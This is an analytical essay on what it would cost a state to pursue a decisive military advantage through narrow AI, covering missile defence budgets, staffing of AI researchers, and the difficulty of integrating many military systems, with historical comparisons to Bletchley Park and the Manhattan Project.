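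In the disarming strike described earlier, each of five steps could fail no more than about once in 14,000 attempts. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector was this reliable, a state would need to test it on around 42,000 independent cases without a single error. A rival with 300 launchers cannot supply that many cases, even if the state has thousands of photographs of each truck, because an error on one photograph is likely to recur on others of the same truck.

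States can partly work around the shortage by photographing their own launchers, simulating a rival's, or learning from a war in progress, as Ukraine does. Simulation is cheap, but a simulated submarine is only as accurate as its designers' knowledge of the real one, and the attacker lacks that knowledge. Fighting produces excellent data about the weapons an enemy uses every day, but much less about its hidden nuclear forces.

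### The hardware around the AI

Missile defence has better public cost estimates than most of the other hardware. Golden Dome, President Trump's planned shield for the United States, would connect existing radars and interceptors and add new interceptors in orbit. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at about $185 billion through 2035, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that developing, deploying and operating such a system for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion.

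The two figures describe different systems. The Pentagon has not said what it will build, so CBO priced its own design, which would meet the aims of Trump's executive order with current technology. Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026) quotes David Mosher, who leads CBO's national security work: "I know nothing about what they're actually building". Guetlein called the estimate a myth and complained that outsiders merely scale up equipment used overseas to the size of the United States. He may well be building something cheaper. But the first stage, which the Pentagon hopes to have in place by 2028, is meant only to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a strike on America's leaders. CBO's figure is more useful here because CBO explains what the money would buy.

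Golden Dome's $1.2 trillion would buy surprisingly little. More than 60 per cent of it, $743 billion, would go on interceptors in space that hit missiles in the first three to five minutes of flight. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's explanation that an interceptor must orbit only 300 to 500 kilometres up to reach a missile in time. At that height it cannot stay over one place, so most of the fleet is out of range at any moment. Keeping 20 interceptors within range, enough to fire two at each of ten missiles, therefore requires 7,800 in orbit.

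Air resistance also brings each satellite down after about five years. The United States would therefore need nearly 1,600 replacements a year and about 30,000 satellites over the life of the system. Each would cost $22 million on average. Cheaper rockets would not help much, because CBO already assumes a low launch price and launches make up less than 5 per cent of this layer's cost.

On these figures, the space layer costs about $74 billion for each missile it can engage at once. If the fleet had to grow in proportion, engaging a hundred missiles at once would cost over $7 trillion. CBO warns that Russia or China could overwhelm its system with their current forces.

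Such a limited shield would be more useful after a first strike had left the rival with only a few missiles. A state that expected to need the shield for only a year could save money by not replacing the satellites. The first 7,800 satellites would cost about $172 billion at CBO's average price, not including the shield's other layers.

Very little of this money would go to AI. The Senate's draft defence budget for fiscal 2027 contains $32 billion for defensive interceptors and an additional $170 million for missile-defence software and its integration, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Some software spending must be included in other items, so the true ratio of interceptor to software spending is surely lower than 190 to 1, but that figure would have to be wrong by a very large factor for software to be the main expense.

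The programme's funding is also insecure, because a project that takes a decade has to get through a budget dispute every year. The administration asked for about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in fiscal 2027, nearly all of it through reconciliation, a separate budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in November that the Republican-led committee thought this reliance threatened the programme's success. The committee offered $9.4 billion through the regular budget instead.

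### Specialised models or general ones?

Turchin wrote before large language models became useful, and he assumed that a state would build a separate system for each task. A state could now adapt a general-purpose model instead, which could save a great deal of money because a company has already paid for most of the training.

Cyber operations offer the best evidence for adapting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated computer networks for them to attack. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in spring 2026 a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic, completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's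 GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The Anthropic model was also the first to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

Getting these results did not require building a hacking system from scratch. AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text a few letters long) per attempt. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that used all of them would cost about $1,000.

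The results are weaker evidence about real military networks, because the simulated ones are small, the model starts with access already gained, and AISI notes that they lack active defenders and carry no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also tested no system designed only for hacking, so the general models' records don't show that they are better than specialised ones. And if a model is good at hacking because it is good at programming, reading documentation and planning, a state that relied on it would be using general AI for a narrow purpose. Its success would be weak evidence for Turchin's claim that narrow systems are enough.

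Pruet and colleagues think the boundary between narrow and general AI is blurring "as specialized functions yield to more general systems". OpenAI has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells general systems, but translation and programming have moved in that direction. Pruet and colleagues also exclude image recognition and the last phase of targeting from their subject as narrow applications, but these make up much of the work of finding and hitting launchers.

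*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues the opposite, that the American military needs models "fit to task", which it has tested, certified and connected to its operational systems, rather than the best frontier model. The article offers no test results, but for some jobs the engineering reasons are clear enough. A small drone cannot carry a data centre, and if it depends on a distant one, the enemy can jam the link. A sonar detector does not need to be able to write essays. A small program with one function is also easier to test thoroughly, which matters a good deal when failures must be very rare.

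A sensible state would probably adapt general models for cyber operations, programming and reading intelligence reports, and build small specialised ones for sensors and weapons. The choice between the two affects the budget mainly if the state cannot rely on anyone else's general model. A company might refuse to let a government use its model for a war of conquest, or a foreign government might forbid it. The state could then use an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) or train its own. A figure like Berg and Ho's $244 billion a year would be relevant only if the state chose to train one.

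### A worked estimate

The table shows the cost of a ten-year project in billions of dollars, with a lower column for a fairly lean attempt and a higher column for a large one. The estimates are for a state that already has nuclear weapons, missiles and an ordinary military, and that adapts existing general models where it needs them. Most of the quantities are assumptions, which readers can replace with their own.

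| Component | Working | Lower | Higher | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training specialised models | 100 or 1,000 models at $10 million each, including failed experiments | 1 | 10 | Assumed |
| Collecting and labelling data | Sensor recordings, field trials and expert labels | 5 | 50 | Assumed |
| Technical staff | 5,000 or 20,000 people at $500,000 a year | 25 | 100 | Assumed |
| Running the models | 0.1 or 1 GW of data centres at $8.5 billion per GW a year | 9 | 85 | Unit cost from Epoch AI; size assumed |
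| Additional satellites and undersea sensors | Enough to search for mobile launchers and submarines | 50 | 200 | Assumed |
| Drones | One or five years at $54 billion a year | 54 | 270 | Annual sum from MeriTalk; duration assumed |
| Missile defence | Pentagon's estimate, or ten years of a system like CBO's | 185 | 800 | Lower figure sourced; higher derived from CBO |
| Integration and testing | 10 or 30 per cent of the rows above | 33 | 455 | Assumed |
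| **Total** | | **about 360** | **about 1,970** | |

The annual data-centre cost comes from an Epoch AI model that spreads the price of servers and buildings over their useful lives. A gigawatt costs about $13 billion a year if the servers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. The drone figure is what the Trump administration requested to expand drone production in fiscal 2027. The higher missile-defence figure adds two generations of space interceptors, at $172 billion each, to the roughly $450 billion cost of everything else in CBO's design. The $450 billion includes 20 years of operation, so it is somewhat too high for a ten-year project.

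Spread evenly, the totals come to about $36 billion and $197 billion a year. As a share of the economy, the first is well below the Manhattan Project's peak, and the second is between the Manhattan and Apollo peaks. Either would be a small part of the $1.45 trillion that the administration sought for defence in fiscal 2027. A government that wanted its own general-purpose model on Berg and Ho's scale would have to spend about $730 billion more over three years.

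The first four rows, which cover the AI and the people who build it, make up an eighth or less of each total. This share depends on the assumptions, but training could cost ten times as much and still not account for most of the total. Falling AI prices would save little.

Both totals understate the cost of a decisive advantage because they leave out replacing weapons used in the attack and responding when rivals build more missiles or better decoys. The $200 billion for sensors is the least certain figure, since there seems to be no public estimate for a network that could follow every submarine of a nuclear rival. If that figure is too low by a factor of ten, the higher total more than doubles, to about $4.3 trillion.

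## How many researchers would it take, and of what kind?

A few hundred researchers could probably devise the methods for a set of narrow-AI systems. A state would also need thousands of engineers to connect and maintain the systems, and perhaps tens of thousands of people to operate them. Turchin uses the word "minds" for all of these people, but a state can have plenty of one kind and very few of another. The United States and China both have enough researchers, but either is more likely to run short of engineers it can trust with secrets who also know how a military works.

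### Researchers, engineers and operators

Small teams produced the best-known narrow systems. DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player in even games on a full board, has 20 authors, and its 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2 has 34. These lists omit the people who designed Google's chips and the biologists whose results DeepMind used to train AlphaFold. But a state that already had that kind of support would need only 600 researchers to run 20 projects of 30 people each.

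Even a large general-purpose model may depend on a fairly small core of researchers. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart found that only 31 of the 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers had worked on all seven. An analysis by *The Economist*, published in Spanish by La Nación as *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff.

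The companies are much larger than these teams. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to its stock-market filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). A growing number of AI company staff do integration. Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together have about 800 "forward deployed engineers", who work inside a customer's organisation and build AI systems for it. The figure is an estimate based on LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions, since neither company publishes one. Most of these engineers joined within the last year, which suggests that customers were struggling to use capable models by themselves. An army with old computers and separate secret networks would presumably need more help than a bank.

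A technical advantage can require many people besides researchers, as the Manhattan Project shows. It had about 129,000 workers at its peak in June 1944, of whom some 84,500 were construction workers and most of the rest ran the plants. Young women, many just out of school, operated the machines that separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They did not know what the machines were for, but in a trial they produced more than the scientists did.

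Breaking Enigma took clerks as well as mathematicians and machines, though Turchin treats it as a victory for a machine. Bletchley Park, where the British did this work, had nearly 9,000 staff by January 1945, about three-quarters of them women. In October 1941, Alan Turing and three colleagues wrote to Winston Churchill to complain that they could not get enough people. One section had stopped working nights because it was short of about twenty untrained clerks, which delayed the discovery of the German navy's cipher settings by at least twelve hours every day.

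### What extra people can speed up

Adding researchers brings diminishing returns for several reasons. The first few teams take the most promising ideas, and later teams tend to repeat their work or try something less likely to succeed. Some steps must wait for the result of an earlier experiment. Coordination also takes more time as a group grows, because the number of possible pairs rises faster than the number of people, from 45 pairs among 10 people to 4,950 among 100. As an illustration, if output rose with the square root of the number of researchers, doubling the staff would raise output by 41 per cent, and doubling output would take four times the staff.

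Labelling is different because people can label each image or recording separately. The cost estimate above allowed for a hundred million labels at ten dollars each. If an expert costs $100 an hour, that pays for six minutes per label, or ten million hours in total. About 5,600 people could do this in a year, and 11,200 could do it in six months. Testing can be divided similarly, with one crew running a trial in the desert while another runs one at sea. Maintenance needs people roughly in proportion to the number of sites and machines. A state must still find enough instructors, and it can't turn a new recruit into an experienced sonar analyst in a few weeks.

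A government with money can therefore hire more labellers or technicians fairly quickly. Top researchers are harder to add and cost far more. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts Anthropic's staff costs above $100,000 per person per month. The earlier cost estimate allowed $25 billion to $100 billion for 5,000 to 20,000 technical staff over ten years. At $1.2 million a year each, they would cost $60 billion to $240 billion. Most of them would not be top researchers, so the lower range is probably closer. If a state had to outbid the companies for only a few hundred people, the expense would be very small relative to its budget.

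### Would a secret agency stay ahead?

Turchin had in mind a secret agency such as America's National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes communications. He concluded that such an agency would always be ahead of public knowledge, because it could read everything that outside researchers published and would have no duty to share its own discoveries. He put the NSA at about 40,000 employees and a budget of around $10 billion, and compared it with Google, which had 72,000 employees in 2016. Those figures are now dated. Anthropic, which did not exist when he wrote, spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes.

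An agency that knows all the public research and one secret knows more than the public does, so the argument is right to that extent. But a rival's agency can read the same papers, so an agency that only absorbed other people's research would have no lead over that rival. An agency's lead is only what it has discovered for itself, minus whatever the rival has discovered in secret.

Absorbing research also takes skill, because papers rarely include everything a team needs to reproduce their results, and people who have done similar work are much better at filling the gaps. Since 2018 the leading American companies have become more secretive about how they build their best models, so an agency can absorb less research at the frontier. Open-weight models partly make up for this, but rivals have equal access to them.

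A reader who had worked in cryptography raised another objection in the comments on an online version of Turchin's paper. Cryptographers generally thought the NSA was 20 to 30 years ahead of public research, he wrote, and its mathematicians mostly ignored academic work because it was behind. He said the agency kept its lead by doing its own research and discouraging others from publishing. It also recruited pure mathematicians, whereas building AI takes programmers and engineers. Turchin replied by asking why the NSA had missed the opportunity if it was not decades ahead in AI. The commenter essentially answered that AI had not been the agency's business.

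The declassified record suggests that a lead of 20 to 30 years is too high an estimate even for cryptography. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at the NSA's British counterpart, invented what became the RSA cipher, four years before academics did. IBM's designers knew of differential cryptanalysis, an important code-breaking technique, in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published it about sixteen years later. These leads were still very useful, but both discoveries needed only a few clever people and very little equipment, which is not true of most modern AI.

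More recent evidence comes from inside the American security establishment. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, report "little ability to use the most powerful AI models" for many important defence needs, mainly because the government lacks suitable computing and buys things slowly. They also think that neither the national laboratories nor the rest of the defence establishment is doing enough to avoid being surprised by a foreign breakthrough. The laboratories have a reason to emphasise the gap, since they would benefit from a larger budget, but the situation described is still far from that of an agency that is always ahead.

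None of this rules out a secret programme. Turchin argued that open sources would not reveal the most serious ones, but hiring can reveal them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. People would likewise notice if several hundred well-known AI researchers stopped publishing and left their employers.

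### Where the best researchers work

The best comparison over time uses researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026), traced about 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. It defines a researcher's country of origin as the country where they took their first degree. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* gives some of the numbers behind Carnegie's percentages.

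| Measure | US, 2022 | US, 2025 | China, 2022 | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all sampled researchers who took a first degree there | 20% | 13% | 46% | 57% |
| Share of all sampled researchers who work there | 46% | 34% | 27% | 41% |
| Share of the country's own graduates who work there | about 90% | 89% | 57% | 69% |

China now employs more top AI researchers than the United States, largely because it trains far more researchers and keeps more of them. Ma and Yang say it probably keeps more because China's AI industry has grown and American visa rules have tightened. Ma told an interviewer that Chinese pay has come fairly close to Silicon Valley's, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

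The United States still attracts many more researchers than it loses. For every American-trained researcher working in China, 30 Chinese-trained researchers work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment also reports an American net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and a Chinese net loss of 1,729. Each figure is the difference between the number of sampled authors who studied in the country and the number who now work there, so it reflects moves over whole careers, not only those made in 2025.

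About three-quarters of the sample works in the United States or China, which fits Turchin's claim that only they have enough people. But if the sample is representative, roughly 6,400 of the conference's authors work elsewhere, and the 20 projects imagined above would need only 600. No single government can direct all 6,400, though. South Korea keeps 77 per cent of its graduates and Europe 60 per cent, while India keeps only 10 per cent of its 411 graduates in the sample, or about 40 people. Singapore has two universities among the top 20 institutions.

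These figures have several weaknesses. Hindustan Times notes that the sample has too many academics and too few people from industry, and depends on researchers keeping their online profiles up to date. Ma and Yang say that the academic bias could change the direction of the results for Europe but not for the United States or China. Secret work also doesn't appear in conference papers. A graduate student who helped with one paper counts as much as the person who had the idea, and La Nación reports that 47 per cent of China's AI researchers are students, against 30 per cent in the West.

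A simple headcount is even less informative. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that China had 52,000 AI researchers in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015. Tencent had 992 of them, but DeepSeek, with a much smaller team, became better known abroad for its models.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether the United States can keep Chinese-born or Chinese-trained researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Johnston and Zegart found that 70 per cent of the DeepSeek authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China, and concluded that the United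 States has a retention problem.

The DeepSeek figure can't support that conclusion, because anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is likely to be in China, and people who stayed at Google or Stanford could not be in the sample. Sheehan and Zhuang's method is better for measuring retention because it starts with people in America and tracks who leaves. But it does not measure how many never came to America, which they think is the more worrying trend. The DeepSeek data is more useful for showing that China does not need American training to produce a strong team, since 145 of the 271 authors with known careers had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Still, the people who return can matter a good deal. One of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

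### Citizenship, clearance and the Pentagon's own staff

A secret project cannot hire from this whole pool. The American government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, and the checks can take many months. Hindustan Times reports that about 3,500 of the sampled researchers work in the United States, and that only 34 per cent of them took their first degree there. About 4,100 work in China, and 97 per cent of them trained there.

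If the project can use only people who took their first degree in the country, the American pool falls to about 1,200, while the Chinese pool barely changes. This is only a rough indication, because a first degree is a poor guide to citizenship. Foreigners study in America, and many immigrants later become citizens. Scaled up to the whole conference, the 1,200 becomes about 3,000. A project that needed 600 researchers would have to recruit one in five of them, compared with one in fifteen of all the researchers who work in the United States.

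Governments can make exceptions for foreign researchers. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project. The project also accepted Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, who gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. A narrow-AI project could reduce the risk of such leaks by letting uncleared researchers develop general methods in the open while cleared engineers adapt them to secret data. This would ease the shortage of researchers but increase the demand for cleared engineers.

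Both governments are also restricting people's movement. InfoCom reports that the United States limits visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions involved in military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian work for military ends. China can impose exit bans lasting months or years on citizens who break its export controls in a way that threatens national technological security. The American policy may keep out some spies, but it also turns away people who would have strengthened companies the Pentagon relies on.

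The Pentagon does not know how many AI staff it has. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that needed AI skills, although it had made AI expertise a priority in 2018. In response, the department promised to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and to finish assigning responsibility for the work by March 2027. As of September 2025, GAO had not closed any of its three recommendations.

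The department's civilian staff fell by 10.7 per cent, from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, according to GAO figures reported by DefenseScoop (2026). Because the department had not identified its AI specialists, it could hardly know how many of them had left. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) urged the Pentagon to assess the lessons of its staff reductions so that it could understand their effects.

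### Would they agree to do it?

Some researchers will refuse military work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and roughly a dozen resigned. Google had more than 80,000 staff, so under 5 per cent signed, but the company let the contract expire. The Pentagon lost one supplier, and other companies took over the work. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Turchin, writing in 2018, overestimated the protest's lasting effect.

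Willingness to take part also depends on what people think they are working for. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not, Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience, apparently the only scientist to do so. A government would surely find recruiting harder if it announced a plan for world domination, but it would have little reason to announce one. A program that detects ships has an obvious defensive use, and the engineer who writes it need not know what else it will connect to, though the people who join the systems together could more easily guess the aim. Refusals to work would therefore threaten a narrow AI program less than a project to build superintelligence, whose purpose would be hard to hide.

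The 2026 calls to "pace the frontier", including a July letter of that name, are about how quickly companies develop their most capable general-purpose models. A researcher could support these calls and still build a sonar detector for the navy. Anthropic has not offered to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the company's filing as a commitment to let outside evaluators in, but to leave any slowdown to the industry as a whole.

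### Can AI do the researchers' work?

If AI could replace scarce researchers, most of these limits would matter less. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports from the company's filing that its Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. According to the filing, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

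The company reported these numbers itself, in a document meant to sell shares, and they measure only code. Suppose that writing code took up half of all research time in 2024, and that engineers now finish it 45 times as fast. If the other half takes as long as before, research as a whole would go 1.96 times as fast. If code took up a third of the time, research would go only about 1.5 times as fast. So even a generous reading of the figure is consistent with research that has not doubled in speed. Longer code is also not always better code. Epoch AI found that companies use most of their research computing for experiments, which suggests that much of the time not spent writing code goes on waiting for results.

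People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in 2025, the research organisation METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown would probably not recur. But the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to want better evidence than a company's own estimate of how much AI helps it.

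Anthropic also pays an average of more than $100,000 per person per month, which would be strange if its models could do the same work. A good researcher is worth more when directing a hundred AI systems, which could also explain the pay, but in that case AI is making the best people more valuable rather than replacing them. In thezvi's view, AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business plan, but the company still has to achieve it.

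The cost of research could fall quickly for some problems. Generous and colleagues imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year for breaking a cipher, at a cost of about $1.4 million. They estimate that AI systems could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, or perhaps 30 cents each. At that price, an AI's idea is worth trying even if it is only one five-millionth as likely to work as the mathematicians'. They conclude that strategic advantage may soon depend less on scarce experts and more on computing power and energy.

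This calculation depends on easy and reliable checking. Code-breaking is the ideal case, because anyone can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give the right number. The thousand ideas must also differ from one another, but a single model might produce a thousand versions of the same mistake. Generous and colleagues list new ways of identifying undersea vehicles as a problem of the same type, but it fits badly because recordings of a rival's submarines are hard to collect.

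AI could help more with the shortage of cleared staff. Citizenship restrictions don't apply to a model running on the government's own secure computers, and it could do some of the programming that now waits for a cleared engineer. The government would still need cleared people to check the model's work, and the company that made it might object to how the government uses it, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

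## Can many projects be made into one working system?

The United States has combined many projects into one working system for ordinary air strikes, but this took about nine years, and a wider plan to connect all its forces is still unfinished. Turchin lists coordination beside money and researchers, but coordination is harder for a government to supply. The people who run an army's radar programme and a navy's missile programme have their own budgets, secrets and schedules, and someone has to make them accept decisions that suit the whole system better than their own part of it.

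### What coordination has to supply

Suppose one program finds a missile truck in a satellite image and another guides a missile to it. The missile may still miss, even if both programs work perfectly, because they use different coordinate systems. In Tokyo, for example, the same latitude and longitude refer to points more than 400 metres apart in Japan's old national system and the one GPS uses. The project therefore needs shared formats for positions, times and degrees of confidence.

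Somebody must also pay to make the systems work together. If a navy rewrites its sonar software so that air force missiles can use the results, the navy bears the cost and the air force gets most of the benefit. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) warns that when money is short, the US military services may prefer to fund their own capabilities over joint ones. A coordinator who can only recommend spending will struggle to change this, so the project needs one with authority over budgets.

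Secrecy also makes systems harder to combine. GAO describes "swivel chair" analysis, in which people read data from several screens and type it into another system, partly because the data is classified at different levels. A narrow AI program cannot combine two sensors' readings if its operators are allowed to see only one of them.

Systems that pass their own tests can still fail together, and any change to one of them may break a connection. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps told GAO that it made 62 software updates in ten months of a recent deployment, or about one every five days. Twelve programs with two versions of each in use would have 4,096 possible combinations. Nobody could test them all, so someone has to control which versions run together. Joint testing is easier than testing detectors in one respect, because a state can test the links between its own systems thousands of times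 without an enemy submarine.

Finally, one body must be able to settle disputes. In 1940 the American army and navy could both decipher Japan's main diplomatic cipher, and neither would leave the job to the other. They agreed that the army would handle messages from even-numbered days and the navy those from odd-numbered days. A body with authority over both services would probably have chosen a different arrangement.

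### The arithmetic of connections

Linking each of n projects directly to every other takes n(n − 1)/2 links, because each project connects to n − 1 others and each link joins two projects. If the projects instead translate their data into and out of one common standard, each needs only one link.

| Projects | Links if joined pair by pair | Links through a common standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
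| 12 | 66 | 12 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 50 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 300 |

A thirteenth project would add twelve links to the pairwise system and one to the standard. The pairwise figures are upper limits, since some systems have no reason to exchange data. But GAO thinks full command over a contested battlefield requires linking hundreds of critical systems, and even a small fraction of those pairs would be many links.

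A system with fewer links is also less likely to have one fail. If each link works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a system with 66 links will have all of them working about 52 per cent of the time, and a system with 12 links about 89 per cent of the time.

Engineers from every project must agree on a standard, and programmers must adapt old systems to it, before it connects anything. If this takes as much work as building 30 links, twelve projects would need the equivalent of 42 links with the standard and 66 without it. Ten projects would be slightly better off with the standard, but nine would be better off without it, needing 36 links instead of 39. So a small collection of narrow systems may not need a standard, but Turchin's combination of many systems almost certainly would.

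The delay can be worse than the expense. NATO aircraft and ships still share the positions of targets over Link 16, a radio standard that engineers began work on in the 1970s. Replacing it would mean changing equipment on thousands of them.

A standard also limits what information can pass between systems. An undersea sensor's readings may indicate a 60 percent chance that a submarine is in one place and a 40 percent chance that it is in another. If the format has room for only one position, the next program receives the more likely place as though it were certain. A program designed to combine faint readings from many sensors would lose the information it most needs. The designers can include a field for uncertainty, but they need to think of it early, because every later change to the standard means updating all twelve projects or supporting two versions at once. A flaw in the standard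 would affect every system that uses it.

### Codebreaking as a system

British codebreaking in the Second World War shows how much a narrow machine can achieve inside a well-run organisation. For messages enciphered on the German army and air force's Enigma machines, the chain was roughly this:

1. Operators at listening stations wrote down German Morse signals by hand and sent them to Bletchley Park by teleprinter or motorcycle.
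2. Codebreakers looked for a message whose wording they could partly guess, such as a routine report, and called the guess a "crib". Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so they could reject any position where the crib and the message had the same letter in the same place.
3. They turned the match into a wiring diagram for a bombe.
4. The bombe, an electromechanical machine, ran through the possible rotor settings and stopped at those that did not contradict the crib. With three rotors chosen from five, there were 60 arrangements and 17,576 starting positions for each, or just over a million in all.
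5. Staff checked the stops, many of which were false, and worked out the remaining settings. Typists could then decipher that day's messages on adapted cipher machines.
6. Translators and intelligence officers repaired garbled passages, compared the messages with a very large card index, and decided what they meant.
7. Special liaison units, small teams stationed with senior commanders, showed the results to a short list of officers. An officer could not act on a message if doing so would reveal its source. The Allies sometimes sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy first, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft.

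The machine did the fourth step. It saved an enormous amount of labour, but it needed a crib and produced only a list of settings that might be right.

The naval blackout of 1942 shows how much the bombe depended on the rest of the codebreaking system. In February the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could hardly read their messages for about ten months. Codebreakers began reading them again that December, before many fast four-rotor bombes were available. They used a codebook for weather reports that British sailors had taken from the sinking submarine U-559. Two of the sailors drowned in the attempt. The book gave the codebreakers cribs, or likely pieces of the original text, that they could run on the three-rotor bombes they already had.

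Britain also supplied much of the coordination that such a chain requires. Staff from the three services and the Foreign Office worked on one site and shared one stock of bombes. When the codebreakers complained to Churchill about a shortage of clerks, he ordered that they be given everything they wanted as an extreme priority. In 1943, after much British reluctance, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange their work on German and Japanese military ciphers.

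Germany, by contrast, had at least half a dozen codebreaking agencies under rival chiefs. They had skilled codebreakers, and the navy's read much of the Allies' convoy traffic until 1943. But for most of the war no single body could make all the services examine and change their own ciphers, which helps to explain why Germany kept trusting Enigma.

Bletchley gives some support to Turchin's claim that coordination can turn narrow machines into a large advantage. It is weaker evidence that the advantage could be decisive. The codebreakers were extremely useful even though they read some German networks late and others hardly at all, but a disarming strike would have to be much more reliable.

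### The Pentagon's plan to connect everything

The most ambitious modern attempt at integration is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which the Pentagon began in 2019. Its purpose is to connect American forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace with one another and with allies. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.4 billion for it in fiscal 2025.

GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) found that the department had not decided which existing systems would take part or what new ones it needed, and was still working out the cost and schedule. The Air Force's contribution, the Advanced Battle Management System, had delivered no capabilities. Its first release was originally meant to connect F-35 and F-22 fighters to command centres, but the Air Force had dropped the F-22 from it. The two aircraft are a familiar example of incompatible systems, because their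 designers gave them different hard-to-detect radio links that cannot exchange data directly.

Two years later, GAO found some progress. In October 2024 the CJADC2 team listed twelve functions that its systems should perform, such as tracking a target continuously as it moves. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regarded the original slogan, connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter", as unrealistic. But the Pentagon still had no framework for deciding what to fund or for measuring progress. GAO listed separate data-sharing projects in the Army, Navy and Air Force and at eight of the eleven combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations. Officials at several commands could not explain how their work contributed to the common goal.

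Secrecy is a more worrying problem for a project like Turchin's. Officials told GAO that restrictions on moving data between levels of classification caused some of the longest delays, and that they knew of nobody working on a solution. CJADC2's leaders said such problems were beyond their purview. Agreements with allies are another obstacle. Even if the United States has agreed to share data with both Australia and Japan, it cannot put them on the same network unless they have also agreed to share with each other. A common data format does not solve this, because permission to share is still agreed between pairs of countries. Twelve countries would need 66 separate agreements to cover every pair.

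GAO made three recommendations, on guiding investment, sharing lessons and tackling the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted two fully and one in part. GAO still listed all three as open in July 2026. Some work may be further along, because GAO updates that list only after confirming what a department has done.

More money has not clearly solved the problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Big IT Programs Need 'Course Correction,' General Says* reports that the Air Force sought over $1 billion for its battle management system in fiscal 2026, nearly twice the previous year's request, while the general in charge spoke of "too much talk and not enough action". The Army wants nearly $4 billion for its new command system, DefenseScoop reports. GAO has told the Army to produce a detailed fielding schedule and estimate the total cost. The Pentagon agreed, but said the scheduling problem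 no longer prevented the Army from judging whether it had enough time and money.

Smaller experiments have gone much better. The Pentagon's AI office holds a joint exercise about every three months, using live data on operational networks. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told GAO that methods from one of these exercises let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. Efforts to connect everybody seem to stall, but integration seems to work when one headquarters keeps working at a specific task.

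### Project Maven

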